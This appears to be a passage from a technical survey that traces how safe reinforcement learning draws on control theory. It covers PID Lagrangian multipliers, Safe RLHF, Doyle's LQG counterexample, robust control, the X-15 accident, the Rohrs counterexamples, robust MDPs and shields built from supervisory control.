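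*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) pointed out that this update is *integral control*. It acts on the running total of past errors, like the cruise controller that holds its speed on a long slope. The plant is the learning algorithm, with the network's parameters as its state, $\lambda$ as its input, and the measured cost as its output.

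Integral control tends to overshoot. In an invented example, the limit is 25, pursuing reward raises the cost by 10 at every update, and each unit of $\lambda$ lowers it by 10. The algorithm measures the cost, sets $\lambda$ with $K_I = 0.1$, and then updates the policy. The last two columns of the table include a second term that depends only on the current error.

| Update | Cost, integral only | $\lambda$ | Cost, with second term | $\lambda$ |
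|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |

With integral control alone, the cost is back at its limit at update 3, but the multiplier is still 2 because it sums past violations and falls only while the cost is below the limit. By the time the multiplier has come down, the cost has fallen too far, and the cycle repeats every six updates.

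Calculus gives the same picture. Let $x$ be a single policy parameter, $f$ the loss (the reward with its sign reversed) and $g$ the cost minus its limit. Training moves $x$ at the rate $\dot x = -f' - \lambda g'$ and the multiplier at the rate $\dot\lambda = \alpha g$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + (f'' + \lambda g'')\,\dot x + \alpha\, g\, g' = 0.$$

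This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls $x$ towards the limit, and the middle term acts as friction. With little friction, $x$ swings past the limit and back. Stooke and colleagues took this analysis from Platt and Barr, who presented it in 1988 at the conference now called NeurIPS.

### Proportional and derivative terms

The engineer's usual remedy is a *PID controller*, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier to

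$$\lambda_k = \left(K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,(J_k - J_{k-1})_+\right)_+,$$

where $J_k$ is the latest cost, $\Delta_k = J_k - d$ is the present error, $I_k = (I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)_+$ is the running total, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is essentially the old method.

The last two columns of the table use $K_P = 0.1$. At update 1 the error and the total are both 10, so $\lambda = 1 + 1 = 2$, which cancels the upward push of 10 and lowers the cost by another 10. At update 2 the error is zero, so the proportional term vanishes and leaves $\lambda = 1$, which is enough to hold the cost steady. These numbers are convenient, and a real learner would settle more gradually. In the equation above, the proportional term adds $\beta (g')^2$ to the friction, where $\beta$ is the term's strength. This amount is never negative, so it can only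 damp the swings.

The derivative term can act before a violation. If the cost has just risen from 5 to 15, the error is $-10$ and the total is zero. With $K_P = 0.1$ and $K_D = 0.15$, the multiplier is $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, and the next cost is 20 instead of 25.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks under the plain Lagrangian method. In one task, where a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200. A large enough $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot collected less reward. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations during training whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1. The derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the cost as it approached the limit. Separately, rescaling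 the cost's influence to match the reward's made learning almost identical whether the rewards were ten times larger or ten times smaller.

The benefit of the PID method may depend on the task or the tuning. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and the plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Stooke and colleagues had tuned their gains by hand and left the established tuning methods of control theory for later work.

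In this case, reinforcement learning researchers borrowed a definition with full credit, then met a difficulty familiar to control engineers. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues reported spikes in the cost and responded by recomputing the multiplier from scratch at every update. Three years later, Achiam and two colleagues used the standard remedy from control, which they believed nobody had applied to a learned multiplier before. They acknowledged that a penalty method from 1969 has a similar damping effect, so the update rule was more novel than the damping.

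### A limit on the average and a limit on every run

Even a perfectly steady multiplier controls only an average. Suppose a robot's constraint counts each bump into furniture as 1 and each serious injury to a person as 1,000, and limits the expected total per episode to 25. A policy that bumps into furniture 30 times in every episode and injures nobody averages 30, which breaks the limit. Another policy never touches the furniture but injures someone in one episode out of 50, and it is allowed because it averages 20. As long as the limit is positive, counting an injury as any finite number permits some injuries. At 100,000, for example, the constraint would still permit one in every 4,000 episodes.

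Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez set out the alternatives. A designer can limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold $\eta$,

$$\Pr\left(\sum_t c_t > \eta\right) \le \epsilon,$$

or require $c_t \le \epsilon$ at every single step. With $\eta = 25$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second robot fails the probability test, because 2% of its runs exceed the threshold. Guarantees at every step need other tools, such as control barrier functions.

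*Saute RL* reports results from a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. During training, the PID method had an average cost of 13.7, but its worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83. A learner with no constraint had an average cost of 19.9, and its worst 1% cost at least 68. The constraint had lowered the average cost without improving the worst episodes. The Saute RL method aims to satisfy the constraint with probability one by adding information to the state, and its average cost was 0.2, with a 99% quantile of zero. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, had already shown how to rewrite a problem whose discounted loss must almost surely stay within its limit as a standard Markov decision process, and gave a controlled queue as an example.

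Averages can also hide bad policies within a training run. In the table's first cycle, the cost averages exactly 25 over six updates, although two of the policies exceed the limit. Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the average cost over the whole run, but conceded that a wildly oscillating run could score the same as a steady one.

### Safe RLHF

Training language models involves the same trade-off between reward and cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But a helpful answer can be harmful, and a refusal, though harmless, is often useless. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model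 on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones.

They first wrote down the constraint they wanted, that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. Standard reinforcement learning could not easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead. The multiplier follows

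$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its threshold. This is still integral control, now acting on the logarithm of $\lambda$, and its response strengthens as $\lambda$ grows. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and a cost 1 above the threshold, a multiplier of 0.5 rises by 2% and a multiplier of 5 by 22%. There is no proportional or derivative term. Dai and colleagues also estimate the cost with a moving average, which delays the measurement, and delay tends to make oscillation worse. They cite Altman but not Stooke and colleagues, although both papers divide the training objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the steps a reasonable size. Shared code could explain this, and so could independent invention, since the trick is simple.

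Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The workers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round brought new human judgements and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test comes from the first round, in which Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even penalties of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

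Limiting the average is riskier here than in Safety Gym because costs can be negative. In the last two rounds, the average had to be at most $-3$. If 97 answers have a cost of $-4$ each and three seriously harmful ones have a cost of $+20$ each, the average is $-3.28$ and the model meets the limit. If its harmless answers became more harmless, the model could give more harmful ones and still meet the limit. The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe.

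Later work has concentrated on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticises it for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. Safe RLHF also dealt with single exchanges, whereas a person may keep talking to a model indefinitely. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore returns to the infinite-horizon constrained Markov decision process. Its two algorithms do not fit a reward model. The paper proves that they converge to a global optimum and that the number of human comparisons they need grows only polynomially with the required accuracy.

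A convergence guarantee applies to the end of training. During training, methods of this kind also try slightly altered policies to collect human feedback, and these may break the limit. The guarantee in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers those policies too. Its algorithm draws on interior-point methods, which keep the search inside the permitted region instead of correcting it after a violation. When the constraint limits expected cost, however, the guarantee covers each policy's average cost, not the cost of each answer that people see.

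## Robustness to a wrong model

A policy that satisfies a safety constraint in a simulator may violate it on the real system, because the guarantee holds only for the model it was based on. Control engineers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s finding out how small a model error can make a good controller fail.

### The margins of the linear quadratic regulator

For some years the linear quadratic regulator, Recht's test case, seemed to solve the problem of model error. If the plant has one input and the controller measures the whole state, the loop stays stable as long as the input's effect on the plant is more than half as strong as the model predicts, with no upper limit. Engineers call this tolerance a *gain margin*. The loop also has a *phase margin* of 60 degrees, so it stays stable when an oscillating signal arrives up to a sixth of a cycle late.

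Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace this robustness to an inequality that Kalman proved. Let $L(i\omega)$ be the complex number by which the loop multiplies an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ on one trip round. The oscillation sustains itself if this number is $-1$. Kalman's inequality keeps it away from there:

$$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } \omega.$$

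$L$ therefore never enters the disc of radius 1 around $-1$. If the real input gain is $m$ times the modelled gain, the dangerous value of $L$ moves from $-1$ to $-1/m$. The disc covers the real line from $-2$ to $0$, so whenever $m$ is greater than 1/2, the dangerous value stays inside the disc, which $L$ never enters.

This covers a wrong input gain, but other errors can still make the system unstable. Zhang and Fu constructed a case in which the regulator has an arbitrarily small margin against a change in the plant itself, and they proposed a more elaborate controller as a remedy. Holmberg, in *Comments on “A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins”*, showed that this controller did not stabilise even the original plant.

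### Doyle's counterexample

Most controllers cannot measure the whole state, so they estimate it with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a model alongside the plant and corrects the estimate whenever the measurement differs from the prediction. If the plant is linear and the noise Gaussian, a designer can compute the filter and the regulator separately, and the combination is optimal. Engineers call this *LQG control*, for linear, quadratic and Gaussian. By the mid-1970s, design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine had exposed weaknesses in it, and it was unclear which stability margins, if any, it guaranteed. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it guarantees none.

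His example has two state variables, each of which grows if left alone:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The controller sees only $y$. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$ and the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The real input gain is $m$, but the designer believes it is 1. The optimal controller applies $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$ to the estimated state, and the filter corrects both estimates at the rate $d(y - \hat x_1)$, where

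$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

The two states and two estimates together move as combinations of terms $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (6-2d-2f+df)s^2 + \left[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\right]s + 1+(1-m)df = 0.$$

The loop is stable only if every solution has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. The last two coefficients depend on $m$, and they give

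$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

The upper limit is exact in the cases below, and the complete stability test raises the lower limit slightly. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, so the loop becomes unstable if the input is just over 1% stronger than the model predicts. At 2%, the last coefficient is $-1$ and a small deviation doubles about every 16 units of time.

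If the controller could measure both state variables, the equation would reduce to $s^2 + (fm-2)s + 1 = 0$, and the loop would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$. The table compares the two cases.

| $q$ and $\sigma$ | $f$ and $d$ | Tolerated $m$, state measured | Tolerated $m$, state estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 60 | 10 | above 0.20 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
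| 9,600 | 100 | above 0.02 | 0.9903 to 1.0001 |

The filter causes this fragility because it predicts the effect of the controller's commands with $m = 1$. When $m$ is larger, the filter treats part of the extra movement as a disturbance, and the controller then corrects for a state the plant is not in. In Doyle's example, reducing the control weight or assuming stronger noise makes the design more fragile, although engineers had often made these changes in the belief that they reduced sensitivity. No choice of weights allows $m$ to increase by more than 6.25%, since $f$ and $d$ are always above 4.

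The plant in Doyle's example is not especially hard to control. A PID controller tuned by a standard recipe keeps it stable at any gain above about a third of the modelled value. LQG control can also do well if the designer assumes that the disturbance enters only through the plant's input. If the designer assumes that this noise is very strong, the loop recovers almost all of the regulator's margins. Doyle's example therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. He concluded that designers had to test the margins of each one. Recht, in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the original margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion".

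### Robust control

Robust control starts from the error. The designer describes a bounded set of plants that might be the real one, and looks for a single controller that works for all of them. A common description is

$$G_{\text{real}} = G\,(1 + \Delta),$$

where $G$ is the model and $\Delta$ is any stable error below a certain size. In Doyle's example $\Delta$ is just the number $m - 1$, but it can also stand for a delay, a vibration or a slow motor that the model leaves out.

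Size here means *gain*, the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of a signal, measured as a root mean square. For a stable linear system $T$ with one input and one output, this is the peak of its frequency response, called the *H-infinity norm*:

$$\|T\|_\infty = \sup_{w \ne 0} \frac{\|Tw\|_2}{\|w\|_2} = \sup_\omega |T(i\omega)|.$$

Now let $T$ be everything in the loop that a signal passes through between leaving $\Delta$ and returning to it. The *small-gain condition* guarantees stability if

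$$\|T\|_\infty \,\|\Delta\|_\infty < 1.$$

If $T$ can at most double a signal and $\Delta$ passes on at most 40% of it, each trip around the loop leaves at most 80%, and the signal dies out. In *H-infinity control*, the designer chooses a controller that keeps such a norm small. LQG control minimises the average cost under one model, whereas H-infinity control limits the worst amplification of any disturbance, which also limits the harm from any model error in the set.

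The norm would have exposed the problem in Doyle's example before anyone built the controller. With $f = d = 10$,

$$T(s) = \frac{100\,(2s-1)}{(s^2+8s+1)^2},$$

and its peak is 100, at zero frequency. The small-gain condition therefore allows an error of at most 1%, the same upper limit as before. But it allows only 1% in the other direction too, although the loop would survive a 7% loss of input gain. Engineers call this *conservatism*. The condition has to cover every error of a given size, including ones that shift the timing of a signal, so it rejects some harmless ones. A designer who knows more about the form of the error can use a sharper test.

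### The X-15 crash

One of the hardest early tests of adaptive control was on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from dense air almost to the vacuum of space. Moving the tail had a large effect at low altitude and almost none at the top of the flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then tried to keep the gain at that level. It did not need an accurate aerodynamic model in advance. The system flew 65 times between 1961 and 1967, and NASA judged it superior to the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

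On 15 November 1967 an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The trouble began with an experiment in a wing pod that used a commercial motor, although control engineers often use the accident as a warning about adaptation. According to NASA (2015), the experiment had flown without incident at lower altitudes, but in thinner air a high-voltage part arced and disturbed the aircraft's critical electronics.

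Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct what followed. The plane drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right when it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It then turned sideways to its path and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the plane was now in an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller then began a sustained oscillation that prevented any further recovery.

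The 1971 report explains how this could happen. At high altitude the tail had so little effect that the controller set its gain to the maximum. As the air thickened, it had to lower the gain again, and it used small oscillations as the signal to do so. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide these oscillations, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The tail surfaces then moved at their maximum speed and could follow no further commands. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one left no control over the other. This had already made the plane briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. NASA found that it happened again immediately after Adams recovered from the spin.

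Dydek and colleagues used simulation to test the controller's part in the crash. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The old controller lost control of the plane and began to oscillate, while a modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, completed the flight. They concluded that the modern controller would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely. This goes further than their evidence, because the 80% loss was an assumption, an automatic loop replaced the pilot, and the simulated plane never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did.

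The simulation also leaves out what happened in the cockpit. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that electrical and instrument failures substantially affected the pilot's decisions, which led to the loss of control. So the adaptive controller did not start the accident, but it probably removed the last chance of surviving it. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* likewise lists an electrical anomaly as the initiating event and the control system as a contributor. NASA still borrowed concepts from the X-15 for an adaptive controller on its Space Launch System rocket.

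### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew the plant's structure and lacked only its parameter values. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happens when the assumed structure is slightly wrong, as it always is for a physical plant.

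In their main example, the designer believes that the plant obeys $\dot y = -y + 2u$ and wants it to follow the reference model $\dot y_M = -3y_M + 3r$. The controller applies $u = k_r r - k y$ and adjusts both gains. If the model were right, $k = 1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ would match the reference exactly, and no positive value of $k$ could make the loop unstable. The real plant also has a lag between its input and output, about fifteen times faster than the modeled dynamics, which makes the loop unstable when $k$ exceeds about 17.

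The controller changes $k$ at a rate equal to the tracking error multiplied by the measured output. Suppose a disturbance puts an oscillation into both signals, with amplitudes $a$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\varphi$. Their product does not average out to zero, and after a time $t$ it has moved the gain by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\,t\cos\varphi.$$

With $a = c = 0.1$ and $\varphi = 0$, the gain drifts by 0.005 per second. If the amplitudes stayed the same, it would drift by 18 in an hour, enough to make the loop unstable.

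Rohrs and colleagues simulated several inputs.

| Reference $r$ | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$ | None | Stable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3 | Output settles for a long time, then unstable |

At a frequency of 16.1 the plant responds half a cycle late, so the corrections add to the error. The last two cases are more worrying because the output looks acceptable while the gain drifts. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that remainder makes the loop last four times as long.

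Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When an IEEE journal printed the 1985 version of the paper (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues), the journal's editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Work on adaptive control continued, but the result changed what a design had to include. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) write that designers had often neglected robustness in the linear designs underneath adaptive controllers, and they devote a chapter to making the adaptation itself robust. One method is a *dead zone*, which stops adaptation when the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it. Another is *projection*, which keeps the parameters within fixed bounds. In the example above, a bound of 10 on $k$ would stop the drift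 well short of 17. But the designer has to know a safe bound in advance, which is the kind of knowledge that robust control also needs.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the bounded set. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer replaces the transition probabilities $p$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define the goal as the policy with the best result under the worst member of the set:

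$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. If the set allows nature to choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, dynamic programming still works. Bellman's recursion only gains a minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right\}.$$

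Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points if a shortcut works and loses 20 if it gets stuck, while the long way round is worth 5. If the shortcut works 90% of the time, it is worth 7 on average, and an ordinary planner takes it. If the data are consistent with a success rate as low as 70%, the shortcut could be worth only 1, so a robust planner, which plans for the worst case, goes the long way. Compared with taking the shortcut, this loses 2 points on average if the true rate is 90% and gains 4 if it is 70%.

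Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that, for suitable sets, the extra minimum adds almost no computing time. They described their work as robust control of Markov decision processes, and El Ghaoui had worked on robust control for years, so this was not a rediscovery. Operations researchers had also studied uncertain transition probabilities since at least the 1970s. Unlike H-infinity control, the basic theory assumes that the controller can observe the whole state, so it does not protect against the problem in Doyle's example, where the regulator lost its robustness when an estimator supplied its state.

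The assumption that makes the recursion work, which Iyengar named *rectangularity*, can also make it too pessimistic. Suppose a robot's route crosses a frozen lake and then climbs a steep road. In cold weather the robot has a 99% chance of crossing the lake and a 70% chance of climbing the road. In warm weather the chances are 60% and 99%. If the weather stays the same throughout the trip, the robot has a 69% chance of completing it in the cold and a 59% chance in the warmth. A rectangular set also allows warm weather on the lake followed by cold weather on the road, which gives 42%. A robust planner would then prefer a detour with a 50% chance of success, although the original route is more likely to succeed in either kind of weather.

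### Training against an adversary

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya introduced the term "robust reinforcement learning", according to Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, for learning that takes account of input disturbances and modelling errors. They took the idea from H-infinity control, which engineers can write as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance $w$:

$$\min_u \max_w \int_0^\infty \left( c(x,u) - \kappa^2 \|w\|^2 \right) dt.$$

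The opponent tries to raise the cost $c$, but $\kappa^2$ times the energy it uses is subtracted from its score. If it cannot get a positive score when the plant starts at rest, then no disturbance can cause a total cost of more than $\kappa^2$ times its own energy. For a quadratic cost, this means the H-infinity norm is at most $\kappa$. Morimoto and Doya had a program learn both players' strategies by trial and error. On a linearised pendulum, the learned controller matched the solution from H-infinity theory. On the full swing-up task, where the equations are nonlinear, it still worked after changes in weight and friction that made an ordinary learner fail.

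Lerrel Pinto and three colleagues brought the game to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Like Morimoto and Doya, they credited control theory for the idea, citing H-infinity control in their abstract. They trained one neural network to control a simulated robot and another to push the robot off balance, treating modelling errors as extra forces. The networks took turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trained. Their method lacks the certificate of H-infinity control, which covers every disturbance within the limit, because the policy trains only against the disturbances that the other network happens to find. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez add that the two players need to be evenly matched, since the policy learns little from a weak adversary and may not learn the task at all against one that is too strong.

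*Domain randomisation* drops the opponent. Before each episode, the simulator draws values for friction, mass and similar parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $D$, and the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D}\left[J_r(\pi,\xi)\right],$$

where $J_r(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. The method is simple and works with any simulator, including ones whose equations are far too complicated for H-infinity design. But it optimises an average. If one policy earns 100 in 95% of the simulators and nothing in the rest, its average is 95, and the learner prefers it to a policy that earns 90 in all of them. A worst-case method makes the opposite choice. Domain randomisation is therefore better described as parallel work than as a rediscovery of robust control.

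Both kinds of training can also miss failures that develop slowly. In Doyle's loop with an input 2% too strong, a deviation grows by only about 55% in ten units of time. If the training episodes last that long, the policy will probably look sound in all of them. Short episodes would probably also miss the drifting gain in the Rohrs simulations. A control engineer can find the instability in Doyle's example by checking the solutions of the loop's equation, without running any episodes, but nobody can write down such an equation for a large neural network acting on camera images.

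### Choosing the set

In all of these methods, the designer decides which set of model errors to include. The real plant may lie outside the set if it is too small. With too large a set, the controller performs worse because it also guards against plants that do not exist, and there may be no controller that works for every plant in the set.

One answer is to estimate the set from data. Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential learning and control*, do this for a linear plant whose matrices are unknown. After an experiment, the controller has an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the plant's parameters and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for its uncertainty. With a chosen probability, the true parameters lie in the ellipsoid

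$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\theta - \hat\theta) \le c,$$

where $c$ comes from the chi-squared distribution. A plant with two state variables and one input has six unknown parameters, and a probability of 95% then requires $c = 12.6$. The ellipsoid reaches 3.5 standard deviations from the estimate in each principal direction, compared with about 2 for a single unknown parameter. With 60 parameters it reaches 8.9. A guarantee that covers many parameters at once therefore has to allow for much larger errors in each of them.

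More data would shrink the ellipsoid, but experiments use energy and disturb the plant, so Venkatasubramanian and colleagues plan the experiment and the robust controller together. They excite the plant with a mixture of sine waves and choose the amplitudes of the waves to reduce the uncertainty that matters most for the controller's later performance. This combines dual control with robust control, and they cite work on both.

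The probability attached to such a set is only valid if the plant has the assumed form. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues assume that the plant is linear, that the controller measures the whole state, and that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. Suppose an engineer fitted a first-order model to the plant that Rohrs and colleagues used, leaving out its small extra lag. More data would shrink the ellipsoid around the best first-order approximation, and a feedback gain of 20 would be stable for every plant inside it. The real plant would still become unstable at a gain of 17.

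## Shields and the supervisory control of discrete-event systems

Robust control guards against small errors in numbers such as a mass or an input gain. Many safety rules instead concern the order of events. For example, a lift must not move while its doors are open, and a valve that has just opened may have to stay open for a while. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a control theory for enforcing rules of this kind. Thirty years later, reinforcement learning researchers introduced the *shield*, a safety filter that enforces much the same kind of rule on a learning program.

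### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory in which a plant moves from one state to another when an event occurs, such as a machine starting or breaking down. The designer models the plant as an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows labelled with events. The plant's behaviour is the set $L$ of all event sequences it can produce. The specification is a smaller set $K$ of sequences that the designer accepts.

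A *supervisor* watches events and decides at each moment which ones to disable. It can disable only *controllable* events, so in a factory it can keep a machine from starting but not from breaking down. It also cannot make events happen, which is why Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) compare supervisors to parents in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*.

A supervisor can therefore enforce a specification only if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. Let $\overline{K}$ be the set of all beginnings of sequences in $K$, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. $K$ is *controllable* if

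$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

In words, if the plant has behaved acceptably so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, the result must still be acceptable.

*Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) gives an example that fails this test. One robot puts items into a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot empties it. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up, and only into an empty buffer. If it picks up an item while the buffer is full and the second robot then breaks down, the first robot may be unable to meet the deadline. The remedy is a stricter rule that lets the first robot pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

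Any union of controllable sets of sequences is controllable, so the union of all the controllable sets inside $K$ is the largest one. Ramadge and Wonham compute it as a *largest fixed point*. They start with $K$, remove the sequences from which an uncontrollable event can lead outside the current set, and repeat until nothing changes. If the plant has $m$ states and the automaton for the specification has $n$, this takes at most $mn$ rounds. The corresponding supervisor is the least restrictive one because it disables an event only when necessary.

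A supervisor that disables everything it can may be safe but useless. The designer therefore marks the states in which the plant has completed a task and requires the supervisor to be *nonblocking*, meaning that from every state the supervised plant can reach, some sequence of allowed events leads to a marked state. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the supervisor can lock every door but one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal move first. Once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor locks the mouse in, and once the mouse leaves, the supervisor locks the cat in and keeps the mouse to rooms from which it can return.

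### The shield as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from *reactive synthesis*, a branch of computer science that computes a program from a logical specification the program must satisfy however its surroundings behave. The designer writes the specification in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a rough model of what the environment might do. This model needs no probabilities and can leave out everything that does not affect safety.

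From these two inputs, a computer builds a *safety game*. At each step the environment produces an observation $\ell$ and the system answers with an action $a$, which together move the game from state $g$ to state $\delta(g,\ell,a)$. The system wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. The *winning region* $W$ contains the states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. To find it, the computer starts with the set $W_0$ of all safe states and repeatedly applies

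$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{for every } \ell \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

until the set stops shrinking. This is again a largest fixed point. The shield then permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside $W$.

A designer can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. With the second placement, the designer must also decide whether the learner receives a punishment for a rejected action or the reward that the replacement earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

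Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor is the least restrictive one because it has the same property.

### The water tank in both theories

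Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot water tank as their running example. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

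After the valve opens, the level can rise by up to 6 litres before the valve may close, if nobody draws any water. The highest safe level for opening, in whole litres, is therefore 93. After the valve closes, the level can fall by up to 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the lowest safe level for closing is 4. The shield uses both limits.

The recursion finds them automatically. In a simplified version, the level is a whole number from 1 to 99, and the valve is open or closed and must keep its setting for two, one or no more seconds, so there are 99 × 6 = 594 states. The first round removes six states, such as a level of 98 with the valve open for one more second, because the tank may then reach 100. The second removes three more, such as a level of 96 with the valve open for two more seconds, because this may lead to the state just described. The third removes none.

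| Valve | Seconds it must keep its setting | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
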